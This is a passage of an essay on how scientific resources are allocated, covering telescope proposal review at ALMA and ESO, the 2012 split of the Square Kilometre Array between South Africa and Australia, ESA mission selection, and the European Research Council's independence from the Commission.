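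ALMA has also limited what reviewers know about who is applying. In 2019 it began listing each team's members in random order, and from 2021 it concealed their names. Before these changes, astronomers who had applied in every round ranked well above average. Their advantage shrank markedly, starting with the 2019 change, before applicants took over the reviewing. Reviewers had evidently been giving some credit to familiar names. It is harder to say whether this was unfair, because a team that has used a telescope many times may be more likely to get results from it.

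Regional differences are less well understood. Proposals from Europe and North America have ranked above average under both systems, and those from Chile and East Asia below. This could reflect bias, differences in training or the difficulty of writing in English. East Asian proposals have improved since 2022, but Chilean ones have not, although the same changes applied to both. Carpenter and Corvillón suggest that applicants may learn what a strong proposal looks like by reviewing others, but accept that this does not explain why only one region improved.

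The new system allowed a rough test of national favouritism. ALMA used to balance its panels by region, but the new system draws reviewers from the applicants without regional balancing. Europeans now make up 37 to 41 per cent of reviewers, well above their former share. If reviewers favoured their own region, European proposals should have gained. They did slightly worse, by a margin small enough to be chance. However, proposals became anonymous at the same time, which may have hidden such a preference. The result is therefore reassuring about the present arrangement, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who can see where a proposal comes from.

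Language models complicate both the writing and the reviewing of proposals. ALMA lets applicants use generative AI to help write proposals, provided they take full responsibility for the content. Such tools became widespread only around 2023, so they cannot have started the East Asian improvement, though they may have helped it continue. If fluent English used to earn extra marks, these tools should make reviewing fairer, but they also make it easier to submit more proposals. *AstroReview* (2025) proposes a system of several language-model agents that would review telescope proposals and help refine them. If applicants refined their proposals with the same system that judged them, a high score might show only that they had tailored their proposals to that system.

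### Larger panels, anonymity and lotteries

Adding reviewers is the most direct way to reduce the role of luck. Patat's simulations show how far it would go:

| Referees per panel | Share of the top quarter that a second panel would also choose |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 per cent |
| 3 | 45 per cent |
| 6 | 54 per cent |
| 10 | 62 per cent |
| 20 | 70 per cent |
| 100 | 86 per cent |

The gains from adding referees shrink quickly, and a panel of twenty would be expensive to bring together. In distributed review, applicants review each other's proposals, which gives each proposal ten opinions without a meeting. If applicants are as consistent as panel members, as the ESO trial found, their rankings should be somewhat more repeatable than those of six referees who never meet. Panels close part of this gap through discussion, but nobody knows exactly how much.

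Anonymity can stop reviewers from favoring well-known applicants. But ALMA's reviewers disagree about anonymous proposals as much as panels did when they could see the names, and most of the disagreement is about the science.

Others would accept that luck plays a part and use a lottery openly. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 2014 for choosing research at random because, in his view, reviewers favour mainstream work. Reviewers are good at removing weak proposals, though, so a more moderate version would let them do that and then draw lots among proposals too close to separate. Patat estimates that the average grade from a panel of six has a typical error of 0.23 points, while the averages for all requests have a spread of only 0.44. Two proposals 0.1 apart are therefore effectively tied, and drawing lots between them would be more honest than ranking them.

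But reviewers do have some information about the strongest proposals, and a lottery among the whole top half would discard it. A lottery would also do little for unconventional ideas that reviewers had already marked down in the first round. It would be harder to use at ESO than at a funder that only approves or rejects proposals, because ESO uses the ranking to decide which approved observations get priority when the sky is clear and steady.

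Applying again is the easiest protection against bad luck. In Patat's model, a proposal that belongs in the top quarter has a 36 per cent chance of missing it, but only about a 13 per cent chance of missing it twice if different panels judge it. Since ESO moved to a yearly call, unlucky applicants have had to wait a year to try again instead of six months, and the plans for the Fast Track Channel ruled out resubmitted proposals.

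## The Square Kilometre Array site decision of 2012

A country that loses the contest to host a large telescope seldom gets another chance, unlike an astronomer who fails to win telescope time and can apply again the next year. In 2012 the two remaining candidates to host the Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a giant radio telescope, were South Africa with its neighbours and Australia with New Zealand. An expert committee unanimously recommended southern Africa, but three months later the project's members divided the telescope between the two candidates.

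The SKA combines signals from thousands of antennas so they work as one very large instrument. The 2012 plan included dishes for middle frequencies and fixed antennas, called aperture arrays, mainly for lower ones. Most antennas would stand in a central area, with 25 remote stations up to 3,000 kilometres away. Phase 1 would provide about a tenth of the collecting area, and Phase 2 the rest. Physics World put the cost at 1.5 billion euros.

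The project was still a British company, the SKA Organisation, and not yet an intergovernmental organisation. Its eight members were Australia, Canada, China, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The members' meeting did the work of a council, and a board made up largely of the same people advised it.

### Who should judge the sites

When the project cut the candidate sites from four to two in 2006, most people expected Australia to win. Each finalist then began building a large telescope on its proposed site, ASKAP in Australia and MeerKAT in South Africa, partly so that it would still have one if it lost.

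The project's own committee of scientists and engineers had long expected to recommend the site. In 2011 a six-person Siting Group, with no members from the bidding countries, proposed that outsiders make the recommendation instead. The group worried that people who had spent years building agreement among the partners would find it hard to judge between them.

The bidders also argued about the criteria. Australia wanted the assessment to concentrate on the few factors most likely to separate the sites, including radio interference, on which it expected to do well. South Africa feared that a delay would let bidders influence the weights in their own favour. The Siting Group kept a long list of criteria, with 75 per cent of the weight on scientific and technical factors and 25 per cent on others such as tax and security. It left costs out of the score because the estimates were uncertain and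 the host's contribution would be open to negotiation. John Womersley, who chaired the funding agencies' group, warned that it would be a concern if small changes in the weights could change the result.

Moran, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2012), in *Report and Recommendation of the SKA Site Advisory Committee (SSAC)*, describe how the new committee worked. Its twelve members were mostly astronomers but included an executive from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin and two specialists in international science policy. None was based in a bidding country, though one had earlier worked for CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind ASKAP. Observers from the Siting Group, some of them funding agency officials, attended most meetings. The bidders' governments could not contact the committee, and its members reported that no outsider had tried to influence them.

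The members received more than 30,000 pages of material and interviewed both teams in London in December 2011, but did not visit the sites. They then voted in secret on thirteen factors. For each factor, every member divided 20 points between the two bids, so 10–10 meant no difference. The average scores were:

| Factor | Weight (per cent) | Australia–New Zealand | Southern Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
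| Disturbance in the upper atmosphere (ionosphere) | 21 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Measured radio interference | 9 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Legal protection from interference | 9 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Long-term interference | 9 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| Scientific performance of the antenna layout | 17 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Physical conditions | 5 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Disturbance in the lower atmosphere (troposphere) | 5 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
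| Politics, economy and finance | 2 | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| Customs and excise | 6 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Law | 3 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Security | 3 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Employment | 6 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Working environment | 5 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| **Weighted total** | **100** | **9.6** | **10.4** |

### How clear was the preference?

The committee gave the exact totals as 9.60 for Australia and New Zealand and 10.40 for southern Africa, with a standard error of 0.09, and called the result robust. Removing extreme votes or any one member hardly changed it. But these tests mainly measured how far the members agreed with one another, and could not establish whether the weights were right. The result depended heavily on the weights. Southern Africa led by about 11.6 to 8.4 on the scientific and technical factors combined, while Australia and New Zealand led by about 13.1 to 6.9 on the others. With weights of 66 and 34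 per cent instead of 75 and 25, the vote would have been a tie, so Womersley's worry was justified.

The antenna layout mattered even more. If the committee had scored the two layouts as equal and changed nothing else, Australia and New Zealand would have led by about 10.3 to 9.7. Australia's remote stations stretched mainly from east to west, which made images of much of the sky less sharp and short observations less accurate. Southern Africa's stations were more evenly spread.

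Geography was only part of the reason. The Australian team had left out Tasmania, which would have extended the array southwards, because it had not confirmed a fibre connection there in time. The committee also excluded an alternative layout from Australia and a cost comparison from South Africa, because the project had not asked for them. That was fair to both bidders, but it meant that the committee was judging the submitted plans as well as the sites.

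Costs strengthened the case for southern Africa. The committee rated its advantage as low on infrastructure, medium on data transport and high on power. The full telescope would need about 110 megawatts continuously, and South Africa had cheaper electricity and easier access to a national grid. These factors were unscored, and including them makes the recommendation firmer than the vote alone. The committee also found no disqualifying problem at either site and stated that both were capable of hosting the SKA. Physics Today's *Dual sites for the SKA radio telescope* (2012) fairly described the result as slightly favouring South Africa.

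### From one site to two

The board received the report on 16 February 2012. Australia and New Zealand objected within days, and their strongest complaint was about interference at the remote stations. The committee had estimated it mostly from lists of transmitters, with measurements at four remote sites in each region as a check. The estimated typical level was 30 decibels higher in Australia, a thousandfold difference in power. A separate panel of interference experts had warned that such lists were unreliable and had declined to draw any conclusion from them. When the committee set the interference results equal, southern Africa still led, but by less.

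In March the board refused to reopen the assessment, because doing so at one bidder's request could bias an independent process. It also feared that the project would suffer if either bidder left, and encouraged the members to look for a solution that used what both had already built. The Australian director abstained on his government's instructions.

The members met near Amsterdam on 3 April and, as Physics World reported, reached no decision on the site. Womersley, who by then chaired both the board and the members' meeting, proposed a working group to examine a divided telescope. According to SKA Organisation's *Report of the SKA Siting Options Working Group* (2012), the group had to find out whether workable two-site options existed and recommend one if possible, but it was not asked whether two sites would be better than one.

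The working group, which had six weeks to do its work, was much less insulated from the bidding countries than the first committee. It included scientists from South Africa, Australia and New Zealand, and the South African science minister, Naledi Pandor, visited its first meeting unannounced to wish the members well. The Australian member opposed any plan that would leave his country without SKA dishes.

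It found that the members could divide the telescope by type of antenna without damaging the science, provided that each type stayed together on one site. For Phase 2, it found no scientific advantage in a split over a single site. For Phase 1, it saw an advantage in absorbing ASKAP and MeerKAT, which together represented more than 300 million euros of investment. ASKAP's receivers cover a wide area of sky at once, so adding up to 60 SKA dishes to it would create a fast survey telescope, which the original plan had lacked.

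The working group estimated that the arrangement eventually chosen would add 21 to 39 million euros to the capital cost of Phase 1, at most about 8 per cent of its nominal budget, and 5 to 7 million a year to running costs, mostly for power. The Conversation's *Science vs politics in the SKA decision* gave a lower range of 17 to 29 million, but that was the estimate for a different option, with the low-frequency antennas in South Africa. The group had too little time to estimate the extra cost of Phase 2, which would be the much larger part of the telescope.

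Brian Schmidt, an Australian astronomer and Nobel laureate outside the project, thought the total cost would probably rise by 30 per cent. Garrett (2012), in *Dual site SKA1 and SKA2 implementations*, disputed claims that costs would double. He explained that each type of antenna would have had its own central cluster even on a single site, so only the infrastructure for distant stations would need duplicating. Garrett had served on the working group and was defending a plan he had helped to shape.

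### The vote in May

Only the five members that had not bid voted on 25 May, and Physics World reported that a majority chose two sites. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported the split, and Canada was comfortable with it. Italy preferred one site but would accept two if others agreed. China's astronomers wanted a single site, partly because years of work had gone into finding one. The bidders joined the general discussion but left the room while the others settled the details. Australia accepted the result only after its delegates spoke at length with their minister by telephone.

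Under the agreement, South Africa would have most of the Phase 1 dishes, which would be combined with MeerKAT, and Australia would have the low-frequency antennas and the survey telescope. In Phase 2, southern Africa would get all the dishes and the mid-frequency aperture arrays, and Australia would get the low-frequency antennas. The members confirmed this in a resolution that November.

The announcement, reproduced in ASTRON's *Dual site agreed for Square Kilometre Array telescope* (2012), justified the dual site on the grounds that including ASKAP and MeerKAT would produce more science in Phase 1 and make the most of money both countries had already spent. It also acknowledged that the committee had preferred southern Africa. In *Square Kilometre Array site decision*, Pandor said more bluntly that the experts had chosen Africa and the members had divided the telescope "in order to be inclusive".

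### What happened to the plan

The scientific case for using two sites soon became much weaker. In 2014 and 2015 the project redesigned Phase 1 to fit a limit of 650 million euros. It cut the new dishes in South Africa from 190 to 133 and the low-frequency stations in Australia from 1,024 to 512. It also deferred the Australian survey telescope, including all 60 of its SKA dishes. The working group's main scientific argument for dividing Phase 1 between the sites had been based on that telescope.

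More cuts followed. SKA Organisation (2017) described an ordered list of savings that would keep every high-priority scientific aim achievable and let the project restore what it had cut if it received more money. But Physics World's *Square Kilometre Array hit with further cost hike and delay* later reported an estimate of 914 million euros for the full Phase 1 design, against a limit of 674 million. Dividing the array between sites probably contributed to the budget shortfall, but the working group's estimate of the cost of the division is far smaller than that gap.

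The project kept both hosts. It has since become an intergovernmental organisation, the SKA Observatory (SKAO). According to SKAO, construction ceremonies took place at both sites on 5 December 2022. In February 2024, McMullin, a senior manager of the project, presented slides showing work on roads, an airstrip and fibre links in Australia, where the first antennas had been delivered. The basic division is unchanged, with dishes in South Africa and low-frequency antennas in Australia.

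Nobody can know whether Australia would have left if it had lost. Womersley expected a second site to add about 10 per cent to the cost and hoped that keeping every partner would bring in enough money to more than cover this. The project kept the hosts' support but never had enough money for the Phase 1 it had announced in 2012. Critics had feared that the two sites would compete for funds. The hosting agreements took ten years to complete, and at times both countries tried to run their sites as independently of the central organisation as they could.

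### Did politics override the experts?

There is a strong case that the decision was political. Both bidders had accepted the rules before the scoring began, and the committee reached a unanimous recommendation under them. The members then put a different question to a different group, which included people from the bidding countries and could not recommend a single site. The Conversation argued that the decision was not purely political, partly because political and economic conditions counted for only 2 per cent of the score and Australia had won on them. But the scoring is evidence only about the committee's recommendation, which the members did not follow.

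Defenders of the decision can point out that the committee judged both sites suitable and that its preference depended heavily on the weights and the layout. The committee did not study a divided telescope, although its terms of reference allowed it to consider other solutions and the project's scientists had discussed dividing the telescope as early as 2009. The SKA Organisation's members also divided the telescope in a way that fitted the evidence. Southern Africa's biggest scientific advantages were its remote stations and its steadier lower atmosphere, which matter most to the dishes. The low-frequency antennas would mainly use the central area, where Moran and colleagues had found little difference between the sites.

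The second argument explains why dividing the telescope did little scientific harm, but it does not show that the experts chose to divide it. No scientific body advised the members that two sites would be better than one for the whole telescope. The members accepted extra cost and a more complicated organisation to keep two partners that had already invested heavily. Weinberg counted cooperation between nations as a social merit, which specialists cannot weigh on their own. On that view, the governments were entitled to make the trade, though by announcing scientific benefits they made it look less political than it was.

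## How the European Space Agency selects science missions

The member states of the European Space Agency (ESA) agree how much to spend on space science over several years, and how much each will pay, before they choose missions with advice from scientists. The SKA's members, by contrast, chose its sites before they had secured the money to build the full telescope, so a disappointed bidder could still have left and taken its contribution with it.

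ESA also runs programmes that governments can decline to join, in areas such as Earth observation and launchers. Comparing how the same governments act under the two sets of rules helps in judging what makes them accept scientific advice.

### Mandatory and optional programmes

The agency's convention (ESA, 2010) requires every member state to take part in certain activities, including the science programme. All other programmes are optional, and a state joins them by default unless it declares within three months that it is not interested.

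| | Mandatory science programme | Optional programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every member state | Every state that has not opted out |
| What each state pays | A share that follows national income, up to 25 per cent of the total | A share on the same basis, unless the participants all agree on another |
| Who sets the total | The Council, unanimously, for five years | The participants, programme by programme |
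| Who votes | Every state, with one vote each | Participants only, and a new phase also needs states that pay two-thirds of the cost |
| When a state can withdraw | Only by leaving ESA | When costs rise more than 20 per cent above the agreed sum, among other cases |

Any government can hold down the total mandatory budget, because the Council has to set it unanimously. Towards the end of the third year, the Council reviews the total and fixes a new one for the next five years. Between reviews, a state cannot cut its share over a mission it dislikes.

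Scientists therefore have good reason to lobby hardest before each review. Ahead of the ministers' meeting in November 2025, the European Space Sciences Committee's *ESSC Statement CMIN2025* (2025) urged all delegations to support the mandatory programme, exploration and Earth observation. Its writer had sat *ex officio* on ESA's advisory committees in these areas for five years, so the same people can advise on missions and ask governments for money.

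The Council controls the total and annual budgets, but the convention requires a separate body, the Science Programme Committee, to make other decisions about the science programme. Each member state has one vote on the committee, as it does in the Council. At CERN, the Council approves both the budget and the programme.

### Sharing out the contracts

ESA tries to award each country's firms and institutes a share of its contracts that matches the country's share of contributions. It measures this with a return coefficient, the first share divided by the second. If a state pays 10 per cent of the contributions and its firms win 8 per cent of the contracts by value, its coefficient is 0.8. The convention gives 1 as the ideal and does not let the Council set the minimum below 0.8. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so it cannot meet a state's share simply by giving it routine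 work.

Formal reviews take place every five years. If a country seems likely to fall below the minimum before then, the Director-General must propose a remedy, which takes precedence over the agency's ordinary contracting rules. This can conflict with the convention's other aim of free competitive bidding.

The coefficient normally covers mandatory and optional work together. In the science programme, a state can therefore expect roughly its share of the work over time whichever mission wins, so it has less reason to fight for any one of them. In an optional programme, firms from the participating states get particular preference. A government can join only the programmes that suit its industry, so it may care a great deal about a specific project from the start.

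Scientific instruments are an exception. ESA usually pays for a mission's spacecraft, launch and operation, while member states pay for the instruments that their own institutes build. A country whose institutes have designed an instrument for one candidate mission therefore has a national interest in that mission.

### From a call for proposals to a vote

ESA opens each competition with a call for proposals that sets the budget and launch date. It then appoints panels of experts to judge the science, drawing mainly on three standing working groups for astronomy, the Solar System and the physical sciences. Its own specialists assess cost and feasibility at the same time.

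A Senior Science Committee ranks the proposals and makes a recommendation to the Director of Science, who manages the programme. Its members are current and former members of the Space Science Advisory Committee, ESA's most senior group of outside scientists, excluding anyone with a conflict of interest. ESA's *Terms of Reference* for the advisory committee provide for twelve scientists, whom the Director-General appoints after consulting the Director of Science. The advisory committee meets about two weeks or more before the delegates do.

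ESA's management, which receives the advice, has a formal part in choosing these advisers, but governments do not. The advisers report to the Director of Science, though the delegates may ask them for advice on scientific matters. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, by contrast, reports to the Council in person.

The Director of Science tells the Science Programme Committee which proposals ranked highest and authorises competing studies of several of them, which can take years. The experts then meet again and recommend one mission, which the Director proposes to the committee's delegates. Because the delegates vote on a single mission, they can reject it but cannot simply choose a rival from a list. ESA does not commit to building the selected mission until a later vote, called adoption.

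Governments prepare for these votes at home. Britain has an advisory committee for this purpose, as it does for CERN, and its chair attends the Science Programme Committee to advise the delegates, according to the UK Space Agency's *Advisory Committee Chairperson*. The British committee includes space industry representatives and considers skills and commercial spin-offs as well as science. Delegates may therefore come to the vote with national interests in mind, but they cannot bring those interests into the experts' ranking.

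### JUICE and its two rivals

In 2012 ESA chose the first large mission of Cosmic Vision, its science plan for 2015 to 2025. The three candidates had started as joint projects with NASA. In March 2011 NASA warned that it was unlikely to be a major partner on ESA's schedule. ESA gave the teams less than a year to redesign their missions so that Europe could build them alone, for about 870 million euros in 2012 prices.

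ESA's *Selection of the L1 mission* (2012), the paper that the delegates received, sets out the results:

| Mission | Purpose | Working group that backed it | Estimated cost to ESA (million euros) | Realistic launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATHENA | X-ray observatory for studying black holes and hot gas | Astronomy | 907–970 | 2023 |
| JUICE | Spacecraft to study Jupiter and three of its icy moons | Solar System | 830 | 2022 |
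| NGO | Three spacecraft to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space-time | Physical sciences | 1,060 | 2025 |

Each working group backed a mission in its own field, much as Weinberg would have expected. The Solar System group said it could contribute nothing substantial on the other two missions, and the astronomy group compared only ATHENA and NGO. The physical sciences group compared all three and found NGO's case in fundamental physics by far the most convincing. The choice between fields therefore fell to the Space Science Advisory Committee.

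Three of its members had serious personal conflicts of interest. Two of them had leading roles in the working groups, so ESA appointed deputies to report those groups' conclusions. Neither the conflicted members nor the deputies took part in the final discussion and vote. The remaining members reached a consensus on JUICE on 4 April.

The committee's written recommendation was barely a page long and did not explain why JUICE was better, stating only that the committee had weighed the missions' scientific value and their effect on the rest of the programme. It "unanimously recognized the high science value of NGO" and used a plainer phrase for ATHENA. B. S. Sathyaprakash, an astronomer at Cardiff, wrote to ESA to ask whether the committee had ranked NGO highest on science, and why the estimate of its cost had risen shortly before the meeting. According to Physics Today's *Jupiter mission selection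 garners excitement, questions* (2012), he had received no answer by the time it went to press. ESA's head of science planning told the magazine that the discussion belonged to the committee and that its recommendation was what mattered.

ATHENA's supporters collected more than 1,450 signatures and sent their petition to ESA and the delegates (Banks, 2012, *JUICE picked for launch*). Kirpal Nandra, one of the organisers, complained that ESA had kept the details of the decision secret. His complaint was largely fair. ESA gave the delegates a lot of information about cost and technical risk, but the senior committee did not explain why it had chosen JUICE when the only working group to compare all three missions had preferred NGO.

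The Science Programme Committee needed only a simple majority to select JUICE, but its vote on 2 May was unanimous. ESA continued some funding for the losing teams' key technologies and let the teams compete for the next large launch, which it expected in 2028.

The budget probably influenced the scientists before any delegate voted. ESA had told them that all three missions were feasible but would launch at different times and affect the programme differently. JUICE was the only one within the target cost, would launch earliest and used the most mature technology. A committee concerned with the whole programme could reasonably have preferred it for those reasons, even if NGO promised more new science. One NGO scientist complained to Physics Today that ESA now seemed more interested in avoiding risk than in vision.

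### Plasma Observatory, 2026

The latest medium-class competition took almost five years. According to *Seven-spacecraft observatory to study plasma universe*, ESA received 27 proposals after a call in December 2021, cut them to five by November 2022 and to three after short studies in 2023. Teams then spent about two and a half years on detailed designs.

The winner, Plasma Observatory, will use seven spacecraft to measure how energy from the Sun moves through the Earth's magnetic field. Earlier missions could measure only one scale of distance and time at once. Plasma Observatory beat M-Matisse, a mission to Mars, and THESEUS, an observatory for gamma-ray bursts, according to 5min.at's *Grazer Technik fliegt bei neuer ESA-Weltraummission mit* (2026).

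The Director proposed Plasma Observatory at the delegates' June meeting, but ESA reported that the delegates only took note of the recommendation and left the decision until the autumn. They selected the mission on 19 November 2026. This gave them five months to consult their governments, compared with about two weeks between ESA's paper and the vote on JUICE. In its announcement, ESA attributed the choice to the judgement of European scientists but did not name the losing finalists or explain why they lost.

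Several countries had something to gain from the result. MeteoWeb's *Spazio, l’Italia guiderà la nuova missione dell’ESA* (2026) presented it as an Italian success and gave ESA's budget for the spacecraft as about 727 million euros, a figure that ESA's own announcement does not include. National agencies will pay separately for the instruments. An institute in Graz will supply seven on-board computers and help build fourteen magnetometers with partners in Germany and Britain. The result might have been the same without these interests, since the scientific advice and the Director's proposal favoured the same mission. No government is known to have pressed for another candidate.

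At the June meeting, the delegates also extended all thirteen missions that were due for review. This may reflect great trust in the scientists, but it also suggests that delegates find it easier to continue projects than to close them.

### Eddington, the mission that delegates cancelled

Space scientists had hoped that ESA's budget would grow by about 5 per cent a year in real terms, but in November 2001 ministers set tight limits on it. The Director of Science then reworked the whole programme with the Space Science Advisory Committee, industry and the delegations, according to an ESA release printed as Times Higher Education's *'Cosmic Vision 2020'* (2002). The new plan left out a mission to Venus for the time being, but Physics World's *Europe unveils new plan for space science* (2002) reported that it approved Eddington, a space telescope to look for Earth-like planets and study the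 insides of stars.

Eighteen months later the Science Programme Committee cancelled Eddington. The grounding of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in January 2003 had delayed two science missions and added to the programme's costs. ESA lent the programme 100 million euros, which it had to repay from its existing budget by the end of 2006. Times Higher Education's *Critical decisions on Cosmic Vision* (2003), another reprinted release, describes a "long and painful discussion", after which the delegates decided they could start only one new mission. They chose LISA Pathfinder, a test of technology for detecting gravitational waves, and dropped the lander from BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury.

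Physics World's *Ups and downs for big projects* (2003) reported that ESA had never cancelled a mission for lack of money before Eddington, and that a last-minute campaign by more than 400 scientists had failed to save it. Ian Roxburgh, Eddington's coordinating scientist, then hoped to persuade the Council to provide more money, because the Science Programme Committee could only divide its existing budget.

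ESA's release did not report what the scientific advisers recommended in 2003. The delegates may have overruled them on which mission to drop, or followed their advice on how to absorb the loss. In either case, ESA cancelled Eddington because of money, and there is no sign that any state gained from the cancellation.

### Budget, ranking or smaller stakes?

ESA's delegates may accept scientific advice because the budget is fixed, because they trust the experts' ranking, or because each country has less at stake than it does in the choice of a telescope site. The cases best support the first explanation.

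In 2012, governments voted within weeks of each other on JUICE and ESO's Extremely Large Telescope. JUICE would cost just over a billion euros, including about 240 million for instruments, and the first phase of the telescope cost about the same, measured in prices from four years later. Most of ESO's member states also belonged to ESA. ESA's delegates chose JUICE unanimously at a single meeting, but ESO needed four conditional votes to reach its majority. The telescope needed new money from every state that joined, whereas JUICE would be funded mostly from a programme that the states were already paying for, so delegates could vote for it without asking their finance ministers for a large new sum.

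Size therefore does not explain the difference, but the stakes at ESA are smaller in other ways. No country has to host a spacecraft, and the return rule spreads the contracts among countries. A losing team can also enter the next competition. When ESA selected Plasma Observatory, it also named four candidates for the following medium-class mission, which it expects to choose in 2030. SKA's bidders had no second chance. The fixed budget also helps make this possible, because scientists can plan for a later slot only if they expect the money to be there.

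The experts' ranking cannot be the whole explanation, since the SKA's members split their telescope between sites even though the recommendation for one site was unanimous. ESA's scientists were divided between three missions in 2012 until the senior committee settled the matter. Even with a fixed budget, though, delegates without a ranking would themselves have to choose between studying planets and studying black holes, and the obvious way would be to ask whose institutes were building the instruments.

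In September 2026 an advisory committee ranked four candidate missions in Earth observation, which lies outside ESA's mandatory programme. The programme's board of member states took the top three forward, as ESA's *Three Earth Explorer candidates go forward* (2026) describes. Delegates can evidently follow a ranking even in a programme that their governments chose to join. However, this was an easy test, because only one candidate had to lose and the missions belong to a wider programme, FutureEO, so the participating states were not being asked to fund each satellite separately. The board will face a harder test when it has to reduce the three missions to one.

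Vote trading between competitions is still possible under a fixed budget, and outsiders would find it hard to detect. The unanimity rule also gives the most reluctant government great power over the size of that budget. ESA accepted the scientific case for the Eddington mission in 2002 but cancelled the mission a year later, because a rocket failure had used up money that only the Council could replace.

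## The European Research Council, where scientists decide

ESA's member governments fix the science budget before anyone chooses a mission, but their delegates still vote on each mission and can cancel one, as they did with Eddington. Governments have less say in the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's fund for basic research. Ministers and the European Parliament set its budget, and a board of researchers called the Scientific Council then decides what kinds of grant to offer and how reviewers will choose the winners.

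The ERC has no laboratory of its own. Researchers in any field propose their own subjects, and those who win grants work at universities and institutes across Europe. Among the bodies that allocate shared research money in Europe, it probably comes closest to Polanyi's ideal of public funds that follow scientific opinion.

### What the law gives the scientists

The current rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2021/764* (2021), which runs to the end of 2027. The Council of the European Union, in which ministers represent the member states, is a separate body from the ERC's Scientific Council. Under the Decision, the Scientific Council establishes:

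- the ERC's overall strategy;
- its work programme, which sets out the types of grant, the money for each and the award criteria;
- the methods of peer review;
- a code of conduct, including rules on conflicts of interest;
- its position on any other matter that could improve the ERC's research from a scientific point of view.

Under an annex, the Scientific Council also has "full authority over decisions on the type of research to be funded". Panels of experts, not its members, pick individual projects, and the Scientific Council proposes whom to appoint to the panels.

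The European Commission, the Union's executive, formally adopts the work programme, but may depart from the scientists' version only if it considers that version contrary to the Decision. It must then give reasons and put its own text to a committee of member states' representatives, who can block it by a large enough majority. When the Commission accepts the scientists' version, the same committee gives only a non-binding opinion. Governments can therefore stop the Commission from overruling the scientists, but cannot overrule the scientists themselves without changing the law. The Commission may reject the scientists' strategy, peer review methods and other positions only on the same ground, and must again give reasons.

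Other expert boards have much less power under the same law. The board of the European Innovation Council, which supports new companies and technologies, only advises the Commission. The boards for the Union's research "missions" explicitly have no decision-making powers.

The Commission appoints the members of the Scientific Council, but the two must agree on the procedure for finding them, and the Commission must consult the scientific community and report to Parliament and the ministers. For the next round, the Commission set up a committee of six scientists to identify candidates, according to its *Top scientists to identify future members of European Research Council's Scientific Council* (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity for staggered four-year terms, renewable once. The Commission also appoints the ERC's President for a four-year term, renewable once, after a search by an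 independent committee. The Scientific Council must approve both the search process and the candidate.

The scientists do not control their own administration. The Commission appoints the director of the agency that runs the competitions and need only take the Scientific Council's views into account. The law also requires that scientific excellence be the sole criterion for awarding grants and that the ERC work without predetermined priorities, so the Scientific Council could not reserve money for a particular subject even if all its members wanted to.

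### Mauro Ferrari and the pandemic

Mauro Ferrari, an Italian-born nanomedicine specialist who had spent most of his career in the United States, became President of the ERC on 1 January 2020. When Covid-19 spread that winter, he proposed a special ERC programme against it, funding the best scientists to work on drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests and human behaviour. The Scientific Council unanimously rejected the idea in mid-March because the ERC does not choose research subjects.

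Ferrari also worked on a pandemic plan directly with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who he said had asked for his advice. The members of the Scientific Council did not know about this, and one of them, Michael Kramer, called it "the last drip in the bucket" in a *Science* report that the Pulitzer Center reprinted as *EU Science Chief Defends Record After Ouster Over Coronavirus Plans* (2020). On 27 March all nineteen active members asked Ferrari to resign, and on 7 April he did.

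In his resignation statement, which Science|Business (2020) printed with the replies, he gave the pandemic as his reason. He said he had "lost faith in the system itself" and argued that an emergency was no time to worry about the distinction between research that scientists propose and research that funders commission. He did not mention that the Scientific Council had already asked him to resign.

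The members replied the next day in the European Research Council's *Resignation of Mauro Ferrari* (2020), which gave four reasons for their request. They wrote that Ferrari did not understand the ERC's purpose, that he had missed important meetings and spent too much time in the United States, that he had promoted his own ideas within the Commission without consulting them, and that he had let outside academic and commercial work take precedence. They had refused the special programme because it was outside their remit and the Commission was already funding coronavirus research through other channels.

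Ferrari disputed most of this. He told *Science* that the Commission had approved his outside activities in advance, that his predecessors had kept academic posts too, and that nobody had told him his attendance was a problem. He had joined one disputed meeting, on 26 February, by telephone. He also denied wanting to break the rule against calls on set subjects and said he had wanted the ERC to join a coordinated effort with other funders.

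The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. The members' third complaint, about his private initiatives in the Commission, seems to refer at least partly to the pandemic plan, so the plan did contribute to his departure. But his statement left out the complaints about his conduct, and outsiders cannot easily judge those from what either side published.

The law supported the Scientific Council on the substance of the dispute. Christian Ehler, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the research programme, thought Ferrari's proposal contradicted the ERC's legal basis. The Scientific Council could also point to more than 50 current or finished ERC projects, worth about 100 million euros, that were contributing to the pandemic response. These projects are a fair argument for letting researchers choose their subjects before anyone knows which will matter, although the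 count is generous because it includes work on artificial intelligence and social behaviour.

The Scientific Council could refuse more easily because the Union had other money for directed research. By April 2020 the Commission had selected 18 research projects through an emergency call. A funder with no such alternative would have found it much harder to refuse politicians' requests.

### The Commission's proposal of 2025

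Science|Business reported that the Scientific Council wrote to the Commission on 17 June 2025 asking for a permanent, standalone structure for the ERC with its own regulation. A month later the Commission published its plan for 2028 to 2034 in the *Proposal for a Council Decision on establishing the Specific Programme* (2025). The proposal kept the ERC inside the larger research programme, Horizon Europe, and changed several rules on the ERC's independence. The member states have since drafted their own version, the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), which reverses nearly all of those changes.

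| Provision | Law in force | Commission, July 2025 | Ministers' text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's term | Four years, renewable once | Two years, extendable once by up to two | Four years, renewable once |
| Members' terms | Four years, renewable once | Up to four years, extendable once by up to two | Four years, renewable once |
| Work programme | Scientific Council establishes it | Scientific Council establishes a draft | Scientific Council establishes it |
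| Commission's "corporate policies" | No mention | ERC must respect them | No mention |
| Commission's duty to inform and consult governments about the ERC | Yes | No | Yes |
| Office support for the three vice-presidents | Yes | No | Yes |

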